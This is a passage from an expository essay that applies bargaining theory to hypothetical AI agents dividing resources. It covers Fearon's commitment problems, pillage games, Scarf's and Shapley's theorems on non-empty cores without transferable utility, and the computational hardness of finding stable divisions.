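Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars. States usually disagree about several things at once, so they can trade one issue for another or offer money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Fearon concedes that these solutions are often unworkable. Before the Franco-Prussian War, two royal houses could in principle have alternated on the Spanish throne, but this would have broken too many conventions.

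D and E could draw lots. If D wins with probability q, and each AI gets a utility of 1 from its preferred outcome and 0 from the other, D's expected utility is q and E's is 1 − q. Changing q then transfers expected utility between them one for one, much as a payment of money would.

The substitute fails when a third AI, F, joins with the same goal as D. Any increase in q helps D and F equally, so D cannot use it to reward F, and E cannot use it to win F over without giving D the same benefit. Lotteries can transfer utility between opponents here, but not between allies. If D and F both also wanted some private good, they could use that to compensate each other.

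### When a payment is also a weapon

Transferring resources could be risky even if all the AIs valued compute at a constant rate. Compute, matter and energy can help an AI fight, so an AI that gives some away may have to accept worse terms later.

Fearon calls the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. Suppose A and B share an output of 100 units a year, and each values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit this year. A permanent income of 1 unit a year is worth 10 units today. Each side would lose 50 units by fighting a war, and the winner would get all future output. A's probability of winning is 0.3 this year and 0.6 from next year on.

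If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 · 1,000 − 50 = 650 units. If B waits, it can expect only 0.4 · 1,000 − 50 = 350 from a war next year, which is worth the same as an income of 35 a year. A can then demand the other 65 a year, and B will accept. Even if A gives B all 100 units this year, waiting is worth only 100 + 0.9 · 350 = 415 to B, so B attacks.

Both AIs could do better. A permanent split with 70 units a year for B and 30 for A would be worth 700 and 300, compared with 650 and 250 from war. But A would have every reason to demand more once it was stronger, and nobody could make it keep its promise. In general, B attacks if

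δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year's output relative to this year's, and c is B's cost of war in years of total output. In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.005.

Here, B fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even though it has no private information, does not doubt A's motives, and does not expect A to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to states.

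In the example, the balance of power shifts by itself. A payment can also cause the shift, and Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in both cases. Fearon gives the example of Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Fearon (1996) modelled such payments directly in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Each year, one side proposes a division of the territory, and the other accepts it or fights. The odds of winning a war depend on the previous year's division. Suppose A makes the proposals, the total is again 100 units a year, and each side starts with 50. If the odds stayed even regardless of the division, A would take 5 more units at once and then stop, leaving B with 45 a year permanently.

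If each side's chance of winning equals its share, A takes only half a unit in the first year, because B resists a loss that would weaken it. But A can take another slice the next year and continue until B has nothing. No war occurs at any point, since no single slice is worth fighting over. The result changes again if the odds are less or more sensitive to the division:

| Effect of 1 more unit on A's chance of winning, near an even split | Result from an even start |
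|---|---|
| None | A takes 5 units at once, then stops |
| Half a percentage point | A's share rises gradually to 60 and stays there |
| 1 percentage point | A takes half a unit a year until B has nothing |
| 2 percentage points | A takes growing slices until B has nothing |

In the last case, who survives depends on the starting point. If A began with less than 45 units, it would have to keep conceding to B until it had almost nothing, even though A makes all the proposals.

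War occurs in this model if a small transfer greatly changes the odds of winning. Suppose A has 50 units a year but would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting is worth 550 to A and peace at 50 a year is worth 500, so A wants more. The only thing B can give up is a chip factory that yields 5 units a year, and owning it would raise A's chance of winning to 0.9. If B hands it over, B gets 45 units this year and then 5 a year, worth 90 in total. Fighting now is worth 350 to B, so B fights. Both would prefer a permanent split of 57 to 43 over war, but A cannot commit to demanding no more than 57.

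Fearon also gives the strongest reply, which is that transfers can prevent a war if the sources of power can change hands reliably and in small amounts. A rising state may give away part of its new strength so that its rival has no reason to attack. Similarly, European diplomats expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains.

AIs might also pay in goods that are useless for fighting, such as machines that run only B's sequencing software. This is safer, but such machines are a poor currency because A and C have no use for them. Compute is attractive as money because it is generally useful, but this also makes it dangerous to hand over. If the AIs could safely merge into one joint agent, they would not need enforceable payments.

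### Pillage games

Fearon's models have only two parties, so they leave out coalitions. Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, studied games in which any coalition can take resources from any weaker one, without cost and with certainty. What a coalition holds contributes to its power. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the formal rule. Let x be the current division and y a proposed one. If W is the group that gains from the change and L is the group that loses, then y dominates x when

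π(W, x) > π(L, x),

where π measures a group's power under the current division. Anyone whose share stays the same stays out of the fight.

A pillage game has neither a number v(S) nor a set V(S) for each coalition, because what A and B can obtain together depends on what they and C already have.

In the simplest version, a group's power is its total wealth. Suppose three AIs have 48 units between them. An equal division does not last, because any two AIs have 32 units and can rob the third, which has 16. The core contains only the divisions in which one AI owns everything or two AIs own 24 each.

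Jordan used a broader idea of stability, the stable set of von Neumann and Morgenstern. No division in a stable set dominates another one in it, and some division in the set dominates each division outside it. When wealth is power, Jordan showed, there is exactly one stable set. For three AIs with 48 units, it contains these divisions, in any order:

- 48, 0 and 0
- 24, 24 and 0
- 24, 12 and 12

The division into 24, 12 and 12 is not in the core, because A could take B's 12 units if C stood aside. But A would then have 36 units to C's 12 and could take C's units too. If C foresees this, it will side with B, and their combined 24 units will match A's. Jordan describes such a stable set as an endogenous balance of power, because the division of wealth itself deters the attack.

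A small payment can destroy this balance. If B pays C 1 unit for some service, A has 24, B has 11 and C has 13. C is now stronger than B and can take everything B has, which leaves A and C with 24 each. A has no reason to step in, since C ends up only as strong as A.

This fragility depends on assuming that the stronger side always wins and that fighting uses up no wealth. If C's chance of beating B equaled its share of their combined wealth, it would win with probability 13/24. On average, C would end the fight with the 13 units it already had, minus the wealth used up in fighting, so it would have no reason to attack.

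The results also depend on what gives a group power. Rowat and Kerber report that Jordan found a stable set for odd numbers of players when a group's power is its total wealth plus a fixed amount per member, though that set may not be the only one. He proved that no stable set exists when power is the product of the group's size and its wealth, each raised to an exponent. In *Dollar voting*, a coalition needs more than half of all wealth, and can then take everything. The core is the same as when a group's power is its wealth, but the stable set is much larger than the core.

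AIs are also likely to differ in strength for reasons other than wealth. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) allow for such differences in *Asymmetric majority pillage games* and find that with three players, the stable set is either unique or does not exist. According to *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), if players can also produce things, the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient outcome. The paper also shows that a broader notion of stability, the legitimate set, can support them all for many kinds of power.

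### Plans whose value depends on the division

If any of these arguments succeeds, the AIs may again face the cooling plant problem and be unable to decide what to build until they decide how to share it.

Suppose A and B, with the same needs for chips and energy as before, can build one of two facilities. The first supplies 30 chips and 10 units of energy, and the second supplies 10 chips and 30 units of energy. Their best results are:

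| Facility | A's utility if A gets everything | Utility of each at equal utilities | B's utility if B gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 chips, 10 energy | 24.1 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 chips, 30 energy | 12.5 | 9.7 | 24.1 |

Each facility has its own Pareto frontier, and the two frontiers cross where the utilities are equal. The chip-rich facility is the efficient choice if A is to do better than B, and the energy-rich one is if B is to do better, so neither facility is better in itself.

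The Kaldor–Hicks criterion, a common test for choosing between plans, also fails when frontiers cross. Under it, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Switching from the energy-rich facility to the chip-rich one passes the test if A gets most of the benefit from the energy-rich facility, but switching back also passes if B gets most of the benefit from the chip-rich one.

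*Assortative Matching in a Non-transferable World* (Legros and Newman, 2002) describes a related problem in the choice of partners. With transferable utility, the partner who adds the most output can outbid its rivals because it can pass on any part of the gain. Without transferable utility, a productive partner may lose out if it can't easily share the gain. Suppose C could produce 10 units with A or 6 with B, but A can pass on at most 3 of the 10 in a form that C can use. If B can offer C 4 units, C will work with B.

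Disagreement also does more damage. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises the worry that even very capable AI systems may fail to agree on one of many efficient divisions, because each has its own standard for an acceptable deal. With transferable utility, they could at least agree on the best plan while they argued over shares. If the frontiers cross, they can't settle on a plan until they resolve that argument.

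### Frontiers that never cross

Parties can all agree on a plan even when utility is not transferable. Demuynck and Potoms (2018), in *Weakening Transferable Utility*, studied a weaker condition, the no-intersection property, under which the Pareto frontiers of any two plans either coincide or never meet. One plan is then at least as good as the other however the parties share the gains.

Under mild conditions, this property allows a single number to rank the plans. Some function h combines the parties' utilities, and each plan has a surplus ρ, such that the frontier of the plan consists of the utilities that satisfy

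h(u_A, u_B) = ρ(plan).

The parties can first choose the plan with the highest ρ and then argue about shares. Utility is transferable only when suitable scales turn h into a sum with one term for each party.

Demuynck and Potoms give an example with no such scales. Suppose a plan with surplus ρ allows any utilities that satisfy

u_A + u_B + u_A · u_B² ≤ ρ.

A plan with a larger ρ allows everything that a plan with a smaller ρ does and more, so the frontiers never cross. Now suppose that scales f and g existed on which f(u_A) + g(u_B) was constant along every frontier. The utilities (1, 1) and (3, 0) both lie on the frontier with ρ = 3, so

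f(1) + g(1) = f(3) + g(0).

Likewise, (3, 2) and (8, 1) both lie on the frontier with ρ = 17, so

f(3) + g(2) = f(8) + g(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms leaves f(1) + g(2) = f(8) + g(0). This would put (1, 2) and (8, 0) on the same frontier, but (1, 2) lies on the frontier with ρ = 7 and (8, 0) lies on the one with ρ = 8. Therefore no such scales exist, and the two parties can agree on the best plan without having transferable utility.

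The no-intersection property also determines when the Coase theorem holds. In one common version of the theorem, parties who can bargain without transaction costs will choose the same efficient plan whoever starts with the legal rights. For A and B, ownership of the compute would then affect how much each gets but not which facility they build.

Demuynck and Potoms consider parties who divide one private good and choose the levels of several shared ones. Every party wants more of every good and would rather abandon the negotiations than receive none of the private good. Demuynck and Potoms prove that the Coase theorem holds in this setting if and only if the frontiers never cross. Transferable utility is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary.

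This middle ground narrows if a unit of the private good taken from one party always becomes a fixed number of units for another, as with freely movable compute. Demuynck and Potoms find that, in this case, the only families of utility functions that keep frontiers from crossing at every possible cost of the shared goods are the generalised quasi-linear ones. These already make utility transferable, so the weaker property is no less restrictive. The frontiers of a particular group of AIs might still not cross at the costs that group faces.

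When the private good does not pass between parties at a fixed rate, a wider range of preferences lets them agree on what to build, but those preferences have to be more alike. In the extreme case, giving one party more of the private good never reduces what the others can have, up to a common limit. The parties can then have any preferences, as long as they all rank combinations of private and shared goods in the same way. AIs with different terminal goals could meet this condition. For example, a theorem prover and a genome sequencer might rank every combination of chips and shared power plants identically. They could then agree on what to build even with no currency in which to pay each other.

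## Scarf's theorem: stable divisions without a common currency

AIs whose frontiers never cross can agree on a plan and disagree only about how to share the payoffs. But with three or more AIs, a pair can leave the agreement. The Bondareva–Shapley test cannot show whether one will, because it adds up coalitions' total payoffs, which are undefined without a common currency. In 1967, the economist Herbert Scarf proved a theorem that works directly with V(S), the set of payoff combinations that coalition S can reach.

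### The balance condition

Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, state the result in one line: every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core. They place three conditions on the sets V(S):

- V(S) contains some payoff combinations but not all of them, and it includes its own boundary. If A and B can get as close as they like to some pair of payoffs, they can reach it.
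- Members can throw utility away. If A and B can reach (18, 12), they can also reach (17, 12).
- Among the combinations that give every member at least what it could get alone, no payoff is unlimited.

The sets do not have to be convex, and none of the conditions requires comparing one AI's utility with another's. Stretching A's utility scale while leaving B's unchanged does not affect whether the conditions hold.

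The condition that does the work is balance. Take any balanced collection of coalitions and any combination of payoffs. If each coalition in the collection could give its own members their part of that combination, the grand coalition must be able to reach the whole of it. For the three pairs, this means:

If A and B can reach (a, b), A and C can reach (a, c), and B and C can reach (b, c), then all three together can reach (a, b, c).

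The weights determine which collections to test, but they never multiply a payoff, so the test doesn't sum payoffs across AIs. If compute moves freely, the condition reduces to the earlier one. Each pair can secure 30 units, enough to give both members 15, so the condition requires that the grand coalition be able to secure the 45 units needed for (15, 15, 15).

The answer changes if the machines are specialised and each pair can build them only in fixed proportions. Suppose that each AI can still secure 10 units alone, and that in each of the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A, the first AI gets 18 and the second gets 12. Each AI gets only 12 with one of its partners, so the best combination within reach of all three pairs is (12, 12, 12). The game is balanced if the grand coalition can supply 12 to each AI and can also copy whatever a pair and a single AI would do separately. The division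 (12, 12, 12) is then in the core. A would like to leave with B and take 18, but B would still get 12 and has no reason to go.

### Scarf's proof

Suppose for now that each coalition has a finite list of options. The options for the specialised machines fit in a small table.

| | A alone | B alone | C alone | A and B | B and C | C and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets | 10 | – | – | 18 | – | 12 |
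| B gets | – | 10 | – | 12 | 18 | – |
| C gets | – | – | 10 | – | 12 | 18 |

Scarf looked for a set of columns whose coalitions form a balanced collection. He also required that, if each AI receives its lowest payoff in those columns, no option in the table gives every member of its coalition more.

The last three columns have both properties. The three pairs are balanced with weights of ½, and each AI's lowest payoff in them is 12. Every column in the table contains at least one payoff of 12 or less, so no coalition can make all its members better off than they are at (12, 12, 12).

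Because the game is balanced and each chosen coalition could give its members these payoffs, the grand coalition can reach them too, and no coalition blocks them. If the grand coalition can improve on them, it moves to its own frontier without making anyone worse off, so no smaller coalition has a new reason to leave.

Scarf proved that such columns always exist by adapting a procedure that Lemke and Howson had devised for finding equilibria of two-player games. The procedure keeps two sets of columns, one for each property, that differ in a single column. At each step it brings the odd column into the other set, which forces exactly one column out. Since every step is forced and reversible, the procedure never returns to an earlier position. There are only finitely many positions, so it must end, and it can end only where the two sets coincide. For coalitions with infinitely many options,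 Scarf used longer and longer lists and took a limit.

Only the final step uses the assumption that the game is balanced. Without it, the path still leads to payoffs that no coalition can improve on, but a balanced collection of coalitions achieves them instead of the grand coalition. Bludov and Musin call the set of such payoffs the fractional core, which is non-empty for every NTU game. In the 42-unit game, the three pairs would each run half the time and every AI would get 15 units.

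This offers some reassurance to AIs that can divide their time among several partnerships. But if three half-time pairs can produce 45 units, then the three AIs could always have produced more than 42 together. The important case is work that can't be divided this way, such as running a power plant that needs two permanent owners. Bludov and Musin also show that the fractional core can be empty when coalitions can threaten outsiders as well as leave them.

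### Shapley's proof

In *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, Shapley (1972) gave a second proof that he thought was easier to follow. The proof extends Sperner's lemma, a result about triangles.

A triangle with corners A, B and C is cut into small triangles that meet edge to edge, and each vertex is labeled A, B or C. The main corners keep their own names, and a vertex on an outer side gets the name of one of that side's two ends. Any labeling that follows these rules produces at least one small triangle with all three labels.

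We can see why by treating each small triangle as a room and each edge with one A and one B as a door. A room with all three labels has one door, and any other room has two or none. The only doors to the outside are on the side from A to B, and their number is odd because the labels along that side start at A and end at B. Someone who enters from outside and never uses the same door twice must either end up in a room with all three labels or leave by another outside door. The paths that leave use outside doors in pairs, so at least one path must end in a room with all three labels.

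Shapley allowed the labels to be coalitions. A vertex on the side from A to B can be labelled A, B or AB, and an interior vertex can be labelled with any of the seven coalitions. He proved that the labels of some small triangle form a balanced collection, such as AB, BC and CA.

To apply this to a game, we let each point of the triangle stand for a combination of low starting payoffs. We raise the three payoffs by equal amounts until no coalition can still provide its members' payoffs, and label the point with a coalition that could do so longest. Shapley placed the triangle so that C's starting payoff is far higher than A's and B's along the side from A to B. Coalitions that include C reach their limit early there, so the labels obey the rule for that side.

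As the small triangles shrink, those with balanced labels converge to a single point. Every coalition in some balanced collection can secure that point's payoffs for its members, and no coalition can give all its members more. If the game is balanced, the grand coalition can reach these payoffs, so the core is not empty.

Following the path through the rooms is also an algorithm for approximating a stable division. Shapley pointed out that listing the players in a different order can change the path and lead to a different solution. Some solutions may not be on any path from the outside, because the vertices around them all carry the same label. Finding every solution requires searching every small triangle.

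### Trade at a moving exchange rate

In the earlier example, the price of a chip in units of energy depended on how A and B divided their resources. Neither chips nor energy can therefore serve as a currency with a fixed value, but a stable division may still exist. Scarf showed that trade produces a balanced game under ordinary assumptions, and Shapley gives a short version of the argument.

Each trader owns a bundle of resources, and any group can redistribute what its members own. Utilities must be continuous and quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse one. The utilities c^0.8 · e^0.2 and c^0.2 · e^0.8 from the example meet both requirements.

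Suppose each pair could reach its members' payoffs in (a, b, c). A would receive one bundle when trading with B and another when trading with C, each worth at least a to A. Give A the average of the two bundles, which is also worth at least a. Do the same for B and C.

The three AIs can afford this. If eᵢ is the bundle that AI i owns, the averages use half of what each pair owns:

½(e_A + e_B) + ½(e_A + e_C) + ½(e_B + e_C) = e_A + e_B + e_C.

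The same calculation works for every balanced collection, with w(S) in place of ½, because the weights of the coalitions containing any one trader add up to 1. The trading game is therefore balanced, so its core is not empty. Shapley's version also lets each trader produce goods, as long as any mixture of its possible production plans is also possible.

The assumption about mixtures holds for some utility functions but not others. Suppose A would get 6 chips and 2 units of energy from trading with B, and 2 chips and 6 units of energy from trading with C. The average is 4 of each. If A's utility is the square root of the product of chips and energy, it is about 3.5 for either trade and 4 for the average. Suppose instead that the two resources are rival chip designs, and A's software can run on only one of them at a time. A's utility is then the larger of the two quantities, which is 6 for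 either trade but 4 for the average, so the argument fails.

Increasing returns alone don't stop the theorem from applying. Squaring A's utility doesn't change how A ranks bundles, so if mixtures were acceptable before, they still are.

The 42-unit game had an empty core, even though compute was a perfect currency, because A and B could turn 10 units each into 30 by working together, and the larger group was too hard to coordinate. Traders who only exchange what they own don't have this problem, but they rely on secure ownership, which is missing in the pillage games.

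### Pooling resources for different goals

AIs might also pool resources to build things that they can all use but do not value equally. Martínez Mori and Toriello study such games with public services in mind. In their opening example, three bus riders each pay a dollar. A long line could serve all three, but the two who live downtown could instead spend their two dollars on a short line that runs more often.

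In the general model, AI i contributes a bundle of resources rᵢ. A plan x lists how much of each good to make, and a matrix M gives the resources that each unit requires. Coalition S can carry out any plan with x ≥ 0 and

Mx ≤ r(S),

where r(S) is the sum of its members' contributions. AI i has a list of values vᵢ, one for each good, and its utility from the plan is vᵢ · x. Each AI counts only the goods that its own coalition makes, and nobody can pay anyone else.

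Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that the core is not empty if no AI puts a negative value on any good. By Scarf's theorem, they only need to show that the game is balanced.

Take a balanced collection with weights w(S), and suppose that each coalition in it could give its members their part of some payoff combination u. Coalition S would do this with a plan x^S that it can afford, so

vᵢ · x^S ≥ uᵢ for every member i of S.

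Now mix the plans in proportion to their weights:

x = Σ w(S) · x^S.

No quantity in the mixed plan is negative. The grand coalition can also afford it, because

Mx = Σ w(S) · Mx^S ≤ Σ w(S) · r(S) = r(N).

The last equality holds because AI i's resources appear once for every coalition that contains it, and the weights of those coalitions add up to 1.

To find what the mixed plan is worth to AI i, separate the coalitions that contain i from those that do not:

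vᵢ · x = Σ (S with i) w(S) · vᵢ · x^S + Σ (S without i) w(S) · vᵢ · x^S.

The first sum is at least uᵢ, since every term is at least w(S) · uᵢ and these weights add up to 1. The second sum is the value to AI i of goods that other AIs chose for themselves, which is at least zero because AI i puts no negative value on any good. So vᵢ · x ≥ uᵢ for every AI, the grand coalition can reach u, and the game is balanced.

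Suppose A, B and C have 10 units of compute each and can build three software libraries, one for each pair. A unit of compute makes one unit of library, which is worth 1 to each member of that library's pair and nothing to the third AI. Any pair can put its 20 units into its own library and get 20 each. The mixed plan puts 10 units into each library. Each AI then gets 10 from each of two libraries, or 20 in total, and no pair can do better on its own.

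If C loses 1 for every unit of the library that suits A and B, the mixed plan gives C only 10. The proof then fails at the second sum, and Martínez Mori and Toriello give a three-player game in which negative values leave the core empty. Their full theorem still holds when AIs dislike some things, provided that no plan available to any coalition is bad for any AI on balance. For example, C can dislike waste heat if the heat comes only with electricity that C values more.

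The result needs no common unit. A can measure its payoffs in theorems and B in genomes, because the proof never adds one to the other. The utilities don't have to be linear either. The same argument works for any utility that never falls when a coalition makes more, as long as a mixture of two plans is at least as good as the worse one. AIs with diminishing returns usually meet this condition.

The condition is that no AI minds what the others produce. A theorem prover that is indifferent to star maps meets it, but D does not, because it wanted no star ever enclosed in solar collectors.

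The mixed plan shows that a stable division exists, but the plan itself is not always stable. Martínez Mori and Toriello describe two players with one unit of resources each and three possible goods. The first good is worth 1 per unit to player 1 only, the second is worth 1 per unit to player 2 only, and the third is worth ⅔ per unit to each player.

| Plan | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of each private good | 1 | 1 |
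| Two units of the shared good | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 1½ units of the shared good, ½ unit of player 1's good | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1½ units of the shared good, ½ unit of player 2's good | 1 | 3/2 |

Each player would choose its private good if it acted alone, and combining the two choices gives (1, 1). Both prefer two units of the shared good, so together they block the combined plan. The core contains the last three plans in the table and every plan between them on the frontier.

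Two AIs that split their resources and acted separately would make the same mistake. Neither ranks the shared good first, so adding up their separate plans would never reveal it.

### Stable games that are not balanced

With transferable utility, a game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. Without it, balance is sufficient but not necessary.

Suppose that only two of three AIs can usefully work together at a time, and that an AI left alone gets 0. A and B get 2 each if they work together. C gets 2 from working with either of them, but its partner gets only 1. The grand coalition can only choose one of the pairs. Each pair can reach its part of (1, 1, 2), but the grand coalition cannot reach the whole, so the game is not balanced. The core still contains (2, 2, 0), where A and B work together, because C cannot offer either of them more than 1.

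Louis Billera found a weaker condition in 1970 that covers this case. In an ordinary balanced collection, the members of a coalition all contribute the same amount of time. Billera let their contributions count unequally by assigning numbers that Predtetchinski and Herings (2004), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*, describe as the power or weight of each player within each coalition. A game has a non-empty core if it passes the balance test for some choice of these numbers.

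In the example, let C count for a tenth of any pair it joins and its partner for nine tenths. Pairs then never use up all of C's time, so every balanced collection without the grand coalition must include the coalition of C alone. The test therefore covers only payoffs that C can get by itself, and the grand coalition can match all of them with (2, 2, 0).

Some games with a stable outcome fail even this test. In an example that Predtetchinski and Herings take from Billera, A and B can divide 2 units between themselves however they like. The grand coalition can give at most 1 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, and every other coalition gets 0. The only outcome in the core is (1, 1, 0).

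If A and B count equally as a pair, then that pair and C alone form a balanced collection. Both coalitions can reach their parts of (2, 0, 0), but the grand coalition cannot reach the whole division. If A counts for more, we must add B alone to the collection to use up B's remaining time, and every coalition in it can still reach its part of (2, 0, 0). If B counts for more, the same problem arises with (0, 2, 0).

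The game is a little artificial, since A and B could normally act as a pair while C did nothing. But an exact condition has to account for such games, so Predtetchinski and Herings let the weights depend on the payoffs being tested. At (2, 0, 0), B counts for more, so the collection must include a coalition in which A gets nothing, which rules out those payoffs. At (0, 2, 0), A counts for more. They prove that a game has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced for some such rule, subject to technical conditions on how the weights vary.

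This has a drawback as a practical test. To show that every game with a non-empty core has a suitable rule, Predtetchinski and Herings build the rule around an outcome in the core, but someone who already knows such an outcome doesn't need the rule.

Exact balance may matter less when there are many AIs. Wooders and Zame (1984), in *Approximate Cores of Large Games*, find that cores are usually empty outside special economic settings, but that large games always have non-empty approximate cores under mild assumptions. In an approximate core, a coalition may still gain by leaving, but only slightly, so a small loss from breaking the agreement could be enough to keep it from leaving.

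*The Core of Discontinuous Games*, a 1993 article, shows that balanced games may have empty cores when players use tie-breaking rules, because a preference that decides ties is no longer continuous. The specialised machines are an example. The division (12, 12, 12) is stable because B has no reason to leave with A. If each AI chose the smaller group whenever two options gave it the same number of units, B would leave with A, and so would C or A when its turn came. Splitting into a pair and a single AI would not be stable either, since the AI left alone could always offer one of the pair 18 units. The game would therefore have no stable division, although it is balanced when one counts only units.

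### AIs that cannot rank every outcome

Scarf's theorem assumes that every AI has a utility function, and an AI with incomplete preferences does not have one. A stable outcome can still exist, because a coalition blocks an outcome only if all its members strictly prefer an alternative, and an AI that cannot compare the two will not join.

Border (1984), in *The Core of a Coalitional Production Economy Without Ordered Preferences*, proved that an economy with a balanced technology has a non-empty core even if its consumers have intransitive preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. No utility function can represent such preferences, so Border could not simply apply Scarf's theorem. His proof requires only that preferences be continuous and convex. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis note that his approach does not need complete preferences either, as long as each player cares only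 about its own results.

*A generalization of Scarf's theorem* (Kajii, 1992) uses the alpha-core to extend the result to players who also care about what others do. As Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis explain, Kajii's method measures how far a pair of outcomes x and y lies inside the region where a player strictly prefers y to x. This distance is positive if the player prefers y and zero otherwise, including when the player cannot compare the two. For a fixed x, the distance behaves enough like a utility for Scarf's theorem to apply.

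Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis remove a technical restriction from Kajii's theorem and give two applications. In one, players are unsure which probabilities to use and prefer a new plan only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution they take seriously. This leaves many pairs of plans unranked, but a stable outcome still exists under the paper's conditions.

The other application concerns a player that is really a group with a voting rule. An AI that chose its actions by polling several internal evaluators would be such a player. Its preferences could easily fail to be convex. Suppose three evaluators score each plan and the AI follows the majority. Compared with the current plan, three alternatives change the scores as follows:

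| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Alternative 2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Alternative 3 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

A majority favours each of the three alternatives over the current plan. Choosing among the three with equal probability leaves each evaluator's expected score unchanged. The current plan is therefore as good as a mixture of plans that the AI prefers to it, which violates convexity. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis avoid this by requiring that at least one evaluator have a veto. That evaluator gains from every change the AI favours, so it also gains from any mixture of those changes.

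Stability is a weaker reason to favor an outcome in these cases than when the AIs have complete preferences. An outcome may be stable only because some AI could not decide whether the alternative was better. If that AI later decided that it was, it might leave.

### Finding and checking a stable division

Even when a theorem guarantees that a stable division exists, the AIs still have to find one. Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find a division in the core, to check whether a proposed division is in the core, and to decide whether the core is empty. The answers depend partly on how one describes the game, since a full list of what every coalition can do doubles in length with each additional player.

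Finding a stable division is hard even in balanced games, where one always exists. Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, proved that the search problem at the centre of Scarf's proof is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that have a solution because a path from a known starting point must end somewhere, although the path may be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its description only if every problem in the class can, including finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) shows that finding an outcome in the core of a balanced NTU game is also PPAD-complete.

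Martínez Mori and Toriello proved that checking whether a proposed division is stable is co-NP-complete in their resource-pooling games. A blocking coalition and its plan are a short proof that a division is unstable, but there may be no short proof that a division is stable. The result holds even if there is only one resource, every player contributes one unit of it, no player puts a negative value on anything, and the proposal gives everyone a utility of 1.

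Deciding whether a core is empty may also require working out what the grand coalition can do. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, describe a game by listing only the coalitions whose members can achieve something together that they could not achieve in smaller groups. Deciding whether a game described this way has a non-empty core is NP-complete, with or without transferable utility. Checking a given division is easy, because if any coalition blocks it, a listed one does.

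The hard part in both cases is finding the best way to group the players into the listed coalitions. Once the best grouping is known, deciding whether a stable division exists is easy. But Conitzer and Sandholm found that if the grand coalition can transfer utility among its members and smaller coalitions can't, the problem stays NP-complete even when the grand coalition's total is known.

The reason is the condition that keeps a coalition from leaving. With payments, A and B stay if their payoffs add up to enough, which is a single linear inequality, but without payments they stay if at least one of them has enough. A program that looks for a stable division must therefore choose which AI to satisfy for every option of every coalition, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

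A common currency can therefore make a stable division much easier to find, even where one would exist without it. Martínez Mori and Toriello cite Guillermo Owen's 1975 result on resource pooling with payments. Using his method, the AIs could solve one linear program to get a price for each resource, then pay each AI the value of its contribution at those prices. The resulting division is always in the core. Checking whether an arbitrary division is in the core can still be hard with payments, but the AIs would not need to check this one, because the prices prove that it is.

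These hardness results describe worst cases as games grow, so they matter little for three AIs, which can form only seven coalitions and check each by hand. Twenty AIs can form about a million coalitions, and in a resource-pooling game a computer could check them all, because each check is a linear program. A hundred AIs can form about 10³⁰, too many for any machine to check one by one. Greater intelligence might help the AIs find shortcuts in particular games, but no method works quickly in every case unless widely held conjectures such as P ≠ NP are false.

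An AI that wants to break an agreement faces the same difficulty, because it has to find a coalition that would block the agreement. Still, the AIs cannot count on a proof that no such coalition exists. Martínez Mori and Toriello caution that blocking coalitions may still form in most circumstances. For practical use, they developed an algorithm that searches for the best plan within the core and applied it to service planning for Chicago's buses.

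## How payments create or destroy a stable division

A common currency can make a stable division easier to compute, if one exists. With two parties, it generally also makes one more likely to exist, because those who gain from a plan can compensate those who lose. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* (Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay) models two fully informed states that negotiate over a policy. Without payments, the state making the offer concedes just enough to match what the other could get by walking away, so the policy depends on their relative power. If they can also pay each other, they choose the policy with the largest joint gain, and power affects only the size of the payment. For example, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year to keep cotton subsidies that the World Trade Organization had ruled against.

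Kennard and colleagues find that even between two parties, payments sometimes raise the risk of failure if the state making the offer doesn't know how good the other's alternative is. But with full information, the only coalition that can leave a two-party agreement is a single party, which has nobody to pay. Payments therefore give the two parties more ways to agree without improving either one's alternative. With three parties, two can leave together and pay each other, so payments can also improve the alternative to an agreement among all three.

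### An AI that dislikes what the others build

Martínez Mori and Toriello guarantee a stable division when no AI puts a negative value on any good, and they use a three-player game to show what can happen when one does. In a version of that game with the same numbers, AIs A, B and C share a site, and each has one unit of budget, enough to build one generator or one battery. A and B each value a generator at 2/3 and a battery at 1/3. C also values a battery at 1/3, but it values each generator at −2/3 because the vibration disturbs its telescopes.

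Everyone in a coalition benefits or suffers from everything the coalition builds. If C leaves, it moves to a quiet site where the generators no longer affect it. This assumption matters a good deal when harm can cross from one coalition to another.

| Plan for all three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 batteries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 generator, 2 batteries | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 2 generators, 1 battery | 5/3 | 5/3 | −1 |
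| 3 generators | 2 | 2 | −2 |

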